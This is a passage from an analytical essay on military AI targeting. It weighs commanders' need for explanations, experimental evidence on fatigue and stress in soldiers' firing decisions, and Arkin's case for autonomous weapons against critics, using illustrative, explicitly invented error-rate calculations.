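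The trivia players provide some support for this. They could also mute an agent to stop it from answering on its own, and they based that decision mostly on its recent accuracy. Muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, and teams achieved 79 percent of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But 73 percent of their muting decisions came later than the ideal moment, often after the agent had lost them points. In a war, an officer who judges a system by its recent accuracy learns its weaknesses from wrongful strikes.

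### Which kind of understanding does each argument need?

Wood's comparison with dogs and people is a good argument against requiring commanders to know how the model works. A general doesn't understand how a scout's brain works, but can ask the scout where he stood, what he saw and when, and can send someone else to look. When a dog sits down beside a bag, its handler can have the bag opened. Because the evidence can be checked in both cases, the comparison gives no reason to accept a target from software that can't supply any evidence for it.

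The USS Vincennes's 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner also fits this pattern. Wood blames poor teamwork and cites an account in which the crew had too much confidence in the ship's combat system. Kahn and colleagues stress that the crew rejected correct information from it. On either account, understanding how the software calculated would not have saved the passengers. The system had recorded the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. They needed a display that made it unmistakable whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

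A commander can rely on a system's track record instead of its explanations only if the system has one. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it and are, in practice, testing it on the battlefield. If so, a commander who gives up explanations in favour of tested reliability may have neither. The shortage of testing also weakens the case for explanations, because only tests can establish whether an explanation accurately reflects how the system decided and whether it helps officers make better decisions.

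Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith and set their software to avoid false alarms, even if it then misses more real targets. Under those assumptions, opaque software does limited damage. The accounts of Lavender describe an army that knew the system had a 10 percent error rate and used it anyway. The Israeli military disputes these accounts, but even if they are wrong, a rule for weapons has to work for armies that are careless or in a hurry. But such armies would also be the most likely to treat explainability as a formality. They could buy a heat map, display it beside every target and claim to comply.

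A strict requirement could also lead to more deaths if explainable software makes more mistakes. Suppose an opaque system gets 10 targets in 1,000 wrong and an explainable one gets 30 wrong. If reviewers catch half of the opaque system's errors by checking the evidence, five wrongful strikes remain. The explainable system does better only if reviewers catch more than 25 of its 30 errors, or 83 percent. None of the experiments on explanations shows an effect nearly that large. If the two systems are equally accurate, or the explainable one is only slightly worse, the explainable system could easily lead to fewer wrongful strikes.

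The arguments for requiring commanders to understand targeting software are strongest when they concern the evidence behind a target and the conditions in which the software fails. A commander who has to verify the vehicle under the trees needs a dated picture and the detector's record in woodland. The factors that led to a particular output matter most to people who contest or investigate an error, and the software's inner workings matter mainly to engineers. A rule requiring armies to show officers the source and age of every record behind a target, and the conditions in which the software fails, would be harder to satisfy with a heat map than a general requirement for explanation. It would also have exposed the weakness in the Minab file.

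Such a rule would still leave a gap, because explanations cover only what the software has flagged. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a screen on which AI highlights a single building while aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. The software has already determined which options reach the commander. Even a perfect explanation of that building would not cover the empty warehouse that the software ranked lower or the launcher that it missed. To judge these omissions, a commander needs to know how often the system misses things and what it prioritizes.

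The factors behind an algorithm's output matter more to a commander when nobody can check the output by looking. If software scores a man as a probable fighter, for instance, the reasons for the score are a large part of the evidence about him. Advice on strategy is even harder to check. An article in War on the Rocks raises concerns about commanders carrying out an AI's possibly brilliant plans without being able to follow the reasoning, and suggests that more creative AI will be less comprehensible. Nobody can run the same war 300 times to find out how often such plans succeed. Without a test record or a picture to check, a commander who can't follow the reasoning has very little basis for trusting the plan.

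## How do fatigue and stress change soldiers' decisions to shoot?

Experiments only partly support the idea that exhaustion leads soldiers to attack the wrong targets, an assumption behind the claim that a machine would decide better than an exhausted soldier. Tired soldiers overlook things, and in one live-fire test they shot more often when they should have held back, but they still aim and follow rules surprisingly well. Fear and anger are harder to study because researchers can't put volunteers in mortal danger, so much of the evidence comes from a survey of troops in Iraq and from investigations of mistaken attacks.

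### A tired mind and a quick trigger

In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* (2017), Head, Tenan and colleagues tested 20 US infantrymen on a firing range. On one day, each man spent 49 minutes pressing a button whenever a screen flashed any digit except 3. On another, he watched a 49-minute documentary about trains. After each session he took a rifle to a foxhole, where silhouettes popped up for 0.6 seconds at a time. He had to shoot if the white lines on a silhouette formed a T and hold fire if one line was tilted. Eight in ten silhouettes called for a shot.

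| | After the digit task | After the film |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong shots | 48% | 32% |
| Failures to fire at a real target | 7% | 6% |
| Hit rate | 76% | 78% |
| Average time to fire | 0.79 seconds | 0.79 seconds |
| Soldiers' rating of the shooting task's workload | 89 | 94 |

Only the difference in wrong shots was statistically significant. Soldiers aimed as well as before but were worse at holding their fire. Head and colleagues think that shooting at most of the silhouettes makes pulling the trigger a habit, and that mentally tired soldiers are slower to stop a movement they have already begun. In line with this, the men who fired fastest after the digit task made the most wrong shots, whereas speed and errors were not significantly related after the film.

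The experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The digit task and the shooting test both required soldiers to hold back a response they had been repeating, so the first wore out the ability that the second measured. In a village where almost everyone is a civilian, a soldier has less of a firing habit to overcome. The researchers also counted shots fired in the gaps between silhouettes as wrong shots, so the figures include errors other than confusing friend and foe.

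The experiment tested the effect of 49 minutes of monotony rather than lack of sleep, since the men had been told to sleep at least seven hours. This makes it relevant to people far from the front, such as an analyst who confirms one correct box after another and must stop at the rare wrong one, a job much like the digit task. Head and colleagues cite an earlier US Army experiment in which participants spent three hours on simulated sentry duty, telling friends from foes. Those who had taken caffeine made fewer errors as time went on than those who had taken a placebo.

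### What fails first without sleep

Lack of sleep affects vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, before it affects most other skills. Kamimori, McLellan and colleagues (2014), in *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning during extended periods*, studied 20 special forces soldiers who worked through three nights. The soldiers went about 30 hours before their first chance to sleep, a four-hour afternoon break. Half chewed gum that gave them 800 milligrams of caffeine a night, and the other half chewed a placebo.

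The soldiers watched a building from almost 200 metres away for two hours, twice a night, and wrote down any activity they saw. Each session included six events of about five seconds each, and a perfect record earned 18 points. Soldiers on caffeine averaged 10.8 points and those on the placebo 6.1. The placebo group reported sleeping through about an hour of each watch, compared with 20 minutes for the caffeine group, so sleep may explain much of the gap in scores.

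The same soldiers' reasoning held up better. In a test of simple logic, the placebo group took longer to answer (2.5 seconds against 1.9) but got slightly more answers right (31 out of 32 against 30). The two groups did equally well at clearing a room with live ammunition, where they had to shoot at pictures of terrorists but not hostages.

The shooting result is weak evidence that sleep loss leaves such decisions intact. Soldiers took the test at ten in the evening, which on the second and third days was after the afternoon's break. They were slowest at other tasks in the early hours, when they were not tested on shooting. Kamimori and colleagues had no rested group, did not record how long soldiers took to decide and gave no error rates. With 17 men in the final comparison, they could have missed a small or moderate difference.

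*Physiological Monitoring Under Varied Conditions of Workload and Fatigue* (Kelley, Vogl and colleagues, 2026) reports a US Army experiment that kept 11 helicopter pilots awake for 34 hours, though one withdrew partway through. As the hours passed, pilots reacted more slowly to a light, missed it more often and got worse at spotting particular sequences in a rapid stream of digits. Their accuracy at naming the colour of a printed word while ignoring its meaning stayed above 90 percent. Their rifle simulator scores didn't change significantly, but only nine pilots supplied usable data, and four of those fell below the Army's qualifying standard in the first session, which left them little room to get worse. Every simulator target was one to shoot, so the test measured aim and speed and not the choice of whom to attack.

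Other studies disagree about whether sleep loss makes shooting less accurate. *Effects of 36 hours of sleep deprivation on military-related tasks* found no loss of accuracy after a day and a half awake. It cites earlier studies in which sleep loss did make shooting less accurate, and suggests that experienced shooters may be more resilient.

*The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, a review of 14 studies of soldiers, surgeons and others in demanding jobs, found that restricted sleep reliably worsened performance on simple vigilance tests. Performance on more absorbing tasks usually held up unless the tasks required people to adapt their thinking. In one reviewed experiment, 15 soldiers spent at most two hours a night in bed. After two nights, they still hit enemy targets as accurately as before but detected fewer of the high-value ones. Harrison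 and Horne (2000), in *The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making*, explain such results by arguing that people make an extra effort on hard, rule-based problems because they find them interesting, but not on dull ones.

Approving a target involves both applying rules and noticing details. A lawyer who has slept badly may still apply the rule on proportionality correctly to the facts in the file, but those facts may be incomplete because an equally tired imagery specialist failed to see a playground.

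### Moral reasoning on two and a half hours' sleep

Two Norwegian experiments on officer cadets bear directly on civilians. In *The Impact of Partial Sleep Deprivation on Moral Reasoning in Military Officers*, Olsen, Pallesen and Eid (2010) gave 71 cadets five moral dilemmas when they were rested and again during field exercises in which they slept about two and a half hours a night for five days. The test's P-score measures how much weight people give to general principles, such as justice, when deciding what matters most in a dilemma. The cadets relied on principles much less when they were short of sleep.

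*Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work*, a later study, found a smaller shift of the same kind in people working nights. It also reports that the cadets in the earlier study averaged about 35 when rested, and that those with high rested scores fell furthest. Some of that fall may be statistical, because people who score unusually high once tend to score lower the next time, whether or not they have slept.

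Accounts differ on what the tired cadets relied on instead of principle. According to Sleep Education's *Sleep Deprivation Impairs Troops' Moral Decision-making Ability* (2010), they went "by the book" and did not become more self-centred. But Olsen's own later paper says the same study found more self-serving judgments. The difference matters because a tired officer who puts himself first is dangerous under any rules. One who clings to the rules may protect civilians well if they are strict, but if they don't fit the situation, or permit a strike that a thoughtful officer would still refuse, he is more likely to go ahead.

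Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik (2013), in *The impact of partial sleep deprivation on military naval officers' ability*, tested whether tired officers anticipate moral problems. They put 62 naval cadets through combat exercises in ship simulators, once rested and once after five days on two and a half hours' sleep. Just before each operation, the cadets had ten minutes to write down every moral and tactical problem that might arise. A typical answer was that the ship might be unable to get target data good enough to tell enemies from local people. Three experts sorted the answers without knowing which ones came from tired cadets.

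Rested cadets foresaw an average of 2.96 moral problems and tired cadets 2.02, a fall of about a third. The number of tactical problems they foresaw fell by a quarter, from 4.70 to 3.51. The problems that tired cadets listed were not significantly less likely or less serious on average. Olsen and colleagues suggest that training had made spotting the obvious problems almost automatic, so tired cadets still thought of civilian casualties but not of the more unusual ways to cause them. The study did not measure what the cadets did in the exercise, and an officer who fails to list a problem beforehand might still handle it well when it appears.

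Longer sleep loss may also make people more willing to accept harsh choices. In *The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment*, Killgore and colleagues (2007) kept 26 healthy adults awake for more than two days. Afterwards, the volunteers took longer over dilemmas in which they would personally have to harm someone, and were more willing to call difficult courses of action appropriate. Those with high emotional intelligence changed less. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine reports that Killgore did not see this as a decline in morality, only as slower and more permissive answers. According to the review *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, few other studies have tested ethical decisions under sleep loss.

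### Do tired soldiers know that they are making mistakes?

People usually notice that they are sleepy, but noticing their own mistakes is harder. The naval cadets rated their sleepiness at 2 out of 7 when rested and almost 5 after five short nights, and the helicopter pilots' ratings rose along with their missed signals. The infantrymen on the firing range made 50% more wrong shots after the digit task, yet they didn't rate the shooting as any more demanding. This is only indirect evidence, because the men were rating workload, not estimating their errors, and they had no feedback on their wrong shots after the practice session. Still, a commander who asks a gunner whether he is fit to continue will probably learn how sleepy he feels, but can't tell from the answer how often he will shoot the wrong person.

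The US Army hopes to detect this decline with sensors. Kelley and colleagues ran their experiment to help develop a system that would track a pilot's pupils, heart and brain activity, predict when his flying was about to get worse, and turn on more of the aircraft's automation. Pupil size changed consistently with fatigue, but the system would also need a threshold for when to step in, which the researchers leave to later work.

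### Anger and combat in Iraq

In 2006, the Army's Mental Health Advisory Team IV surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, in the first such survey to include questions about ethics. Forty-seven percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About 17 percent thought they should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Fifty-five percent of soldiers and 40 percent of Marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent person.

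About one in ten of those surveyed admitted to having mistreated non-combatants, for example by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property when it wasn't necessary. Soldiers who were very angry, had seen a lot of combat or showed signs of a mental health problem were almost twice as likely as others to report doing so. In *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, Arkin cites the survey as evidence that robots could behave more humanely than soldiers.

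Anonymous answers are a reasonable guide to attitudes and probably understate misconduct, since people have more reason to hide a beating than to invent one. They can't show whether anger led soldiers to mistreat people, because heavy fighting could have produced both the anger and the opportunities. The survey is also weak evidence about targeting. A soldier who kicks a detainee knows he is not defending himself, but one who shoots the wrong driver at a checkpoint may have made an honest mistake. The survey did not count unlawful killings, and its figures can't be used to estimate how many wrongful shots angry soldiers fired.

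*Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* summarises an anonymous survey of 679 US soldiers in Afghanistan, which has the same limits. Soldiers who slept too little had more accidents and made more mistakes. But hard-pressed units sleep less and also do more dangerous work, so lack of sleep may not explain the whole difference.

### The airliner that the Vincennes mistook for a fighter

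On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, compared the crew's statements with the ship's recorded data. One sailor had reported a transponder code associated with military aircraft, though the airliner was sending a civilian one. Some of the crew then became convinced they were tracking an F-14 fighter, and they reported that it was descending when the ship's system showed it climbing. The captain had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty's report concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data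 may have played a major part. It called the distortion "scenario fulfillment", which Arkin explains as using new information only in ways that fit what one already believes.

According to the investigation, the ship's combat system recorded the aircraft's altitude and civilian code, and people had to work out from these what the aircraft was. Kahn and colleagues go further and write that the system had identified it as a civilian airliner. The case is therefore good evidence that frightened people can misread accurate data, but weaker evidence that software would have done better.

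Stress was one of several causes. The crew had received intelligence reports that Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and the airliner had left almost half an hour late, which made it harder to match with the published timetable. A calm crew with the same reports might have hesitated longer, but would still have faced an unidentified aircraft approaching its ship in the middle of a gun battle.

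### Stimulants and the bombing at Tarnak Farm

In April 2002 two US Air National Guard pilots, returning at night from a patrol over Afghanistan, saw gunfire on the ground near Kandahar. It came from Canadian soldiers training at the Tarnak Farm range. One of the pilots, Major Harry Schmidt, asked for permission to fire his cannon. An air controller told him to stand by, and then to hold fire. Seconds later Schmidt said he was acting in self-defence, and he dropped a 500-pound bomb that killed four Canadians and wounded eight.

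Both pilots had taken dextroamphetamine, a stimulant that the Air Force supplied for long flights. Their lawyers argued that the pills might have impaired their judgment and that pilots felt pressure to take them. American and Canadian investigators blamed Schmidt for poor flight discipline and for breaking the rules of engagement, and the flight leader, Major William Umbach, for failing to control the situation. They also criticised the leadership of the pilots' unit and how it passed on information, since neither pilot knew that friendly troops were training there. They did not name fatigue or the stimulant as a cause. In 2004 the Air Force found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him.

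These conclusions don't prove that the pilots' judgment was unaffected. No later test could recreate Schmidt's state of mind at two in the morning. The defence also had an obvious motive to blame the pills, and the Air Force had a motive to defend a drug it continued to issue. Experiments on caffeine don't settle the question either. Kamimori and colleagues note that caffeine's effect on complex thinking is less consistent than its effect on alertness, so a stimulant might keep a pilot awake without fully restoring his judgment. It is clear, though, that Schmidt had been correctly told to hold fire and attacked anyway, wrongly believing that the people below were shooting at him.

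### How many wrongful attacks come from fatigue or fear?

The firing-range results can be used to estimate what share of wrong shots fatigue causes. Let r be the error rate of fresh soldiers, t that of tired ones and p the proportion of decisions that soldiers make while tired. If tired and fresh soldiers face equally hard decisions, then

share due to fatigue = p × (t − r) / (r + p × (t − r))

With error rates of 32 percent for rested soldiers and 48 percent for tired ones, fatigue accounts for a third of the errors if everyone is tired, and for a fifth if tired soldiers make half of the decisions. Most of the wrong shots would have happened without fatigue, even in this experiment, which probably exaggerates its effect.

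The sum covers only failures to hold back a shot. It leaves out errors like the one behind the strike on the school in Minab, where well-rested reviewers with the same outdated record could have approved the same target. It also leaves out deliberate crimes and bad orders, such as the instructions for Patriot crews to trust a system prone to false alarms. More sleep would do little to reduce any of these. An army would need to correct its records, change its orders or punish the offenders.

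There are no reliable figures for the share of wrongful attacks due to each of these causes. Investigators look into only some attacks, and armies often keep the results secret. *Sleep and Military Members* repeats an estimate that fatigue plays a part in 12 to 25 percent of the most severe military accidents. But that estimate covers accidents in general, and a driver who falls asleep at the wheel has little in common with an officer who approves the wrong building.

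Even with better records, the shares attributed to each cause would not add up to 100 percent, because most of these attacks needed several things to go wrong together. The airliner's passengers might have lived if the Vincennes's crew had been calmer or if the flight had left on time. An investigator could fairly count their deaths under both stress and poor information. For Tarnak Farm, an investigator could count the missing notice about the exercise and the pilot's decision to ignore an instruction, and might add fatigue if anyone could establish how tired the pilots were. Armies could at least record how long each person who approved or carried out an attack had been awake, which would let researchers compare the error rates of tired and rested people making real decisions.

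## Does a machine that never tires make fewer wrongful strikes?

The best-known argument for letting machines decide whom to attack comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who developed it with funding from the US Army. He argues that fear, anger, frustration and the need to protect themselves lead soldiers to shoot people they shouldn't. Because engineers can build robots without these emotions or this need, robots could in time obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and fewer civilians would die. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin adds that there might then be a moral imperative to use them, as Human Rights Watch has said there is to use precision-guided weapons in cities.

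Fatigue is less central to the ethical argument for autonomous weapons than popular versions suggest. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives six reasons why robots might behave better than soldiers. They can hold fire when unsure because they don't need to protect themselves. They may eventually have better sensors than people. They have no emotions to cloud their judgment, and they don't have to distort new information to fit existing beliefs, as the crew of the Vincennes did. They can combine information from many sources faster, and they can monitor everyone on the battlefield, including their own side, and report violations. Arkin mentions endurance only as a military benefit, alongside range and speed. The argument that a machine would make fewer mistakes than a soldier who has been awake for thirty hours extends his reasoning to a weakness he hardly discusses.

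Arkin (2015) would use autonomous weapons only on narrow missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter in Korea's demilitarised zone. He would limit them to intense wars between states, where they would encounter fewer civilians than in a counterinsurgency. They would operate alongside soldiers, who could override them. He also wants a moratorium until research has established whether they would save civilians. He expects robots to outperform soldiers eventually, "but not soon and not easily", and his team had tested its prototype only in simulation.

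Some people repeat the conclusion without its conditions. According to the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, a co-founder of Foundation, which makes robot soldiers, claimed "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers". Foundation has a commercial interest in this claim, and Arkin rules out using robots in place of soldiers.

### What a robot gains by having no life to protect

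Arkin's strongest point is probably that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. Under the decision rule, the certainty needed to attack is C / (B + C), where B is the value of stopping an attacker and C is the harm of killing an innocent person. Suppose B is 1 and C is 9. A robot can then wait for 90 percent certainty. For a soldier who may be the attacker's next victim, B might rise to 4, so he fires at 69 percent. A robot can also drive closer to look, while a soldier who did the same might be killed.

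The robot will wait only if the army sets it to, and an army with few robots may prefer to protect them. If infantry are walking behind the robot, as Arkin's condition about working alongside soldiers implies, their lives count in B again, which lowers the threshold.

Arkin's account of why soldiers commit war crimes raises a similar problem. He lists 11 possible explanations, and several have as much to do with commanders as with soldiers' emotions, including poor training, unclear orders, high turnover of officers and pressure to produce a high body count. A robot won't seek revenge for a dead friend, but a general who wants a higher body count can have an engineer simultaneously lower the score at which each robot fires.

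Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who opposes the project, makes a different objection to removing emotion. Sharkey, in *Killing Made Easy*, points out that a robot without anger is also a robot without sympathy, empathy or remorse. Soldiers do sometimes spare people out of mercy, though many of those people are enemies whom the law would have let them kill, so their survival doesn't show up in a count of wrongful strikes. (Whether a weapon needs human feeling at all is a separate dispute, in which Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, takes the machines' side.)

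Sharkey would rather spend the money on better ethical training and closer monitoring of troops. Arkin replies that atrocities have persisted despite advances in training. In the 2006 survey of troops in Iraq, 28 percent of soldiers and 31 percent of Marines had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, although they reported having had ethical training. That could mean that training doesn't work, which would support Arkin, or that this training was poor, which would support Sharkey.

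### Errors that a tired soldier would not make

Arkin's design for an ethical robot turns the laws of war and the rules of engagement into prohibitions and obligations that the software checks before the robot fires. Sharkey discusses an example from *The Economist* in which a drone is about to hit a car full of terrorists, detects that the car is overtaking a bus full of schoolchildren, and waits until the car is clear. The rule is a good one, but to apply it the drone must identify the passengers as schoolchildren rather than guards, and the rule doesn't provide a way to do that.

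Sharkey wrote in 2012 that a robot's sensors could detect that something was a human, or at least an animal, but not much else. Vision software has since improved enough to make that part of his criticism out of date, but recognition still fails in the field. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, an interviewee describes software that classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the people who saw the mistake concluded that they could not delegate such decisions. They kept a human to give the final confirmation, more for safety than for ethical reasons.

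A tired soldier might also have confused the two armies, but other failures are more particular to machines. Distribution shift can make a reliable detector unreliable overnight, such as when snow falls or the enemy paints its lorries. Software with a cracked lens may keep producing confident scores unless someone has designed it to check, whereas a soldier with mud on his goggles knows he can't see. Hardware can also malfunction. The United States sent three armed ground robots called SWORDS to Iraq in 2007 but apparently never used them in action. According to Sharkey, an Army official explained that the gun had started to move when it should not have.

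Sharkey asks what would happen if an enemy put weapons on the roof of a school or hospital to trick a robot into attacking it. People fall for such tricks too, but an enemy who captures one robot can test decoys on it in private until one works, and the same decoy may then work on every robot with the same software.

Courage and rest don't correct old data. A machine without fear or fatigue would still have attacked the school in Minab if its only information had been Centcom's target list for Iran, because the mistake was following an outdated record.

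### The people behind the machine still get tired

When soldiers no longer make the firing decision, people who may be tired still label the training images, enter the coordinates, draw the area in which the weapon may attack and decide when to switch it on. An exhausted officer who enters the wrong boundary can cause more wrongful strikes than an exhausted rifleman, because the weapon will attack everything inside that boundary that matches its target profile.

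Supervision is especially vulnerable to fatigue. A person "on the loop" watches a system that is nearly always right and must notice its rare errors. Lack of sleep harms this kind of vigilance first, so automation can move tired people from a job they still do fairly well to one they do badly. Sharkey describes drone operators whose only task was sometimes to decide, in a very short time, whether to veto an attack. He also notes that the US military wanted one soldier to launch attacks by many robots at once, which would leave even less attention for each.

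### How often would the machine have to be right?

A machine that never tires makes fewer wrongful strikes only if it adds fewer errors than the human errors it avoids. An error here is a decision to attack something that isn't a lawful target. The figures in the following example are invented.

Soldiers make errors in 4 percent of decisions when rested and 8 percent when tired. They are tired half the time, so their overall rate is 6 percent. A machine makes errors in 3 percent of familiar cases, meaning those that resemble its training and tests, and in 40 percent of unfamiliar ones. If u is the proportion of unfamiliar cases, then

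machine's error rate = 3% × (1 − u) + 40% × u = 3% + 37% × u

The machine does better than the soldiers if 3% + 37% × u is below 6%, which requires u to be below 3/37, or about 8%. To do better than soldiers who are always rested, the sum has to be below 4%, which requires u to be below 1/37, or about 2.7%.

| Unfamiliar cases | Machine's error rate | Better than soldiers who are tired half the time (6%)? | Better than rested soldiers (4%)? |
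|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | Yes | Yes |
| 2% | 3.7% | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | 4.9% | Yes | No |
| 10% | 6.7% | No | No |
| 20% | 10.4% | No | No |

The example is a little unfair to the machine, because soldiers also do worse in unfamiliar situations. If their error rate rose to 15 percent in those situations, the machine would make fewer errors than soldiers who are tired half the time, as long as fewer than about 11 percent of cases were unfamiliar. Even then, a machine that is twice as good as soldiers at ordinary cases can lose its whole advantage if a small share of cases are unfamiliar.

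Nobody can know u before a war, because a clean test record is weak evidence of how a system will perform on new terrain, and an intelligent enemy will try to raise u. There is little evidence from combat either. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed claim that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Even if the claim is true, it can't be used to estimate how often the drones would have attacked anyone other than enemy soldiers.

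Arkin's restriction to narrow missions is a way to keep u small. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, one of his critics, accepts that autonomous weapons might prove more reliable than people in anti-submarine warfare, air combat and attacks on artillery, where there are few civilian objects for a weapon to confuse with its target. Arkin's own example of clearing rooms fits less well. The mission is narrow, but a room may contain a family, a wounded fighter or a man with his hands half raised.

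Having the machine pass unfamiliar cases to a person can also limit the damage. If 10 percent of cases are unfamiliar and the machine passes all of them to soldiers with a 6 percent error rate, the combined error rate falls from 6.7 to 3.3 percent. If it recognises only half of them as unfamiliar, the combined rate is 5 percent, still lower than the soldiers' own.

Sparrow objects that a machine that can't reliably make ethical judgments can't reliably tell when its judgment is in doubt, because both require the same understanding. This seems right for questions such as whether a wounded man is still a threat. It is less convincing for recognizing pictures, because software can measure how little a picture resembles its training data without knowing what the picture shows. It is harder to answer his practical objection that armies want autonomous weapons largely for situations where there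 is no time to consult a person or no radio link to reach one.

### One fault in every unit

An average error rate doesn't show how the errors are spread. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an army makes 100 attack decisions a day for 100 days. Its soldiers make errors in 6 percent of them, and each error is independent of the others. The army would make about six wrongful strikes a day, or about 600 in all, and almost never more than 15 in one day.

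Now suppose machines with identical software make the decisions. They make three wrongful strikes a day for 95 days, while every case is familiar. Then the enemy introduces a new kind of camouflage, which makes every case unfamiliar for five days, and the machines make 40 a day. The total is 285 + 200 = 485, fewer than the soldiers made. But 41 percent of the wrongful strikes happen in those five days, perhaps all in one district, where hospitals could not cope and the attacks might look deliberate.

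How long the fault lasts matters most in this example. If nobody notices the camouflage problem for 20 days, the machines make 1,040 errors. If commanders notice after one day and put soldiers in charge for the other four, the total is 349. Shared software also has an advantage here, because one correction can repair every unit, whereas retraining all of an army's soldiers takes longer.

To find the fault, someone must first learn that the strikes were wrong. The army can learn this quickly if the machines hit its own side, but if they hit strangers in enemy territory, the news may come from foreign journalists, and the army may not believe it. Even after Minab, a single strike that was already in the headlines, the military's first assessments took up to a week.

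Soldiers' errors aren't fully independent either. The Patriot crews had the same training, and the Minab reviewers had the same outdated label. A bad order can reach a whole army, but soldiers differ in how they read it, and some may hesitate or ask questions. Identical copies of a program given the same input normally do the same thing, without checking with one another whether the input looks wrong.

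### Which alternative does the machine have to beat?

An army that can afford autonomous weapons can usually choose something better than an exhausted soldier, so comparing the weapons only with exhausted soldiers makes them look too good. The army could let its soldiers sleep, have people operate armed robots remotely, or give soldiers software that warns them before they make a mistake. Most of Arkin's six advantages are available through at least one of these alternatives.

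| Advantage on Arkin's list | With a remote operator | With a soldier and advisory software |
|---|---|---|
| No need to protect itself | Mostly | No |
| Better sensors | Yes | Yes |
| No fear or anger | Much less fear, but anger can remain | No |
| No bending of facts to fit a belief | Partly | Partly, if the software points out contradictions |
| Faster combination of information | Yes | Yes |
| Watching and reporting on others | Yes | Yes |

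Remote control removes much of the fear while leaving the decision to a human. Ukraine's ground robots work this way, and RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the operator survives when the enemy destroys one. Under the decision rule, a remote operator can therefore wait for the same 90 percent certainty as the autonomous robot, unless friendly troops are in danger. Operators far from the front can also hand over to a rested colleague at the end of a shift, which a rifleman in a trench cannot do. The machine should then be compared with rested soldiers, who have a 4 percent error rate, and it has to meet the stricter limit of 2.7 percent unfamiliar cases.

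Arkin worries about "numbed killing", in which remote operators lose the sense that they are killing people. Some drone pilots seem to feel it heavily instead. Salinas (2024), in *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?*, describes the strain of watching targets for long hours and the toll of killing them, which can include post-traumatic stress disorder. Remote operators also misidentify people. Sharkey repeats the journalist Seymour Hersh's account of CIA drone operators in Afghanistan who mistook a man for Osama bin Laden and fired a missile that killed three people, reportedly local men collecting scrap metal. The operators were in no danger, so fear for their own lives can't explain the mistake, but a machine working from the same picture might have made it too.

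Arkin himself suggests advisory software as an option. In the invented example, suppose that warnings prevent 40 percent of the soldiers' errors in familiar cases and none in unfamiliar ones. Soldiers who are tired half the time would then make errors in 3.6 percent of familiar cases and 6 percent of unfamiliar ones. The autonomous machine would make fewer errors than these soldiers only if fewer than 1.7 percent of cases were unfamiliar. But the 40 percent may be optimistic, since on-screen labels made no significant difference to the Australian trainees who had to decide whether to shoot. Soldiers might also come to treat the absence of a warning as permission to fire.

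The argument for autonomy is stronger where none of these alternatives is available. Jamming can cut the link to a remote operator, and an incoming missile may leave an operator no time to respond. The realistic alternative to an autonomous weapon may then be a cruder weapon or no attack. Sharkey describes the BLU-108, a submunition that releases four warheads that use heat and laser sensors to find targets such as vehicles. Over a civilian area, it would destroy buses and cars. A weapon that could distinguish a bus from a tank would be better, even if a rested soldier with a clear view would do better than both.

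Arkin also proposes software that decides when *not* to fire, such as a cruise missile that takes account of its surroundings. This may be the most promising version of his idea. If a person has to choose the target and the missile can only call off the attack, its errors may make the army miss targets but don't add civilian deaths, provided that the missile can come down somewhere harmless and that people don't check targets less carefully because of it. A missile that could recognise a playground might have turned away from Minab. An enemy could paint playground markings outside its barracks, and the army would have to accept losing some strikes that way.

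### Is it enough to do better than soldiers?

Arkin doesn't expect robots to behave perfectly. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* agrees, and argues that a machine should be judged by whether it performs better than the average human soldier. Sparrow thinks this is the wrong standard. He argues that nobody could excuse deliberately or negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that others typically kill three. We can demand that soldiers obey the law perfectly, he says, because they are able and free to do so, even though they often fail. In his view, an army that sends out machines knowing they will break the rules can defend itself only by appealing to casualty numbers.

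Sparrow is right that a lower body count doesn't excuse negligence. But his example doesn't quite fit an army choosing between two methods that will both cause some mistakes despite everyone's care. If one will kill 200 innocent people by mistake and the other 300, and these are the only options, choosing the first isn't negligent just because innocent people still die. The comparison has to include every feasible option, though. An army that could have used rested operators and killed 100 can't defend killing 200 on the grounds that its exhausted infantry would have killed 300.

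Some defenders of armed drones make a related argument from consent, saying that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army. Sparrow replies that people who have to choose between two threats to their lives haven't agreed to either. Their preference is evidence about which threat is worse, but it doesn't make the strikes acceptable.

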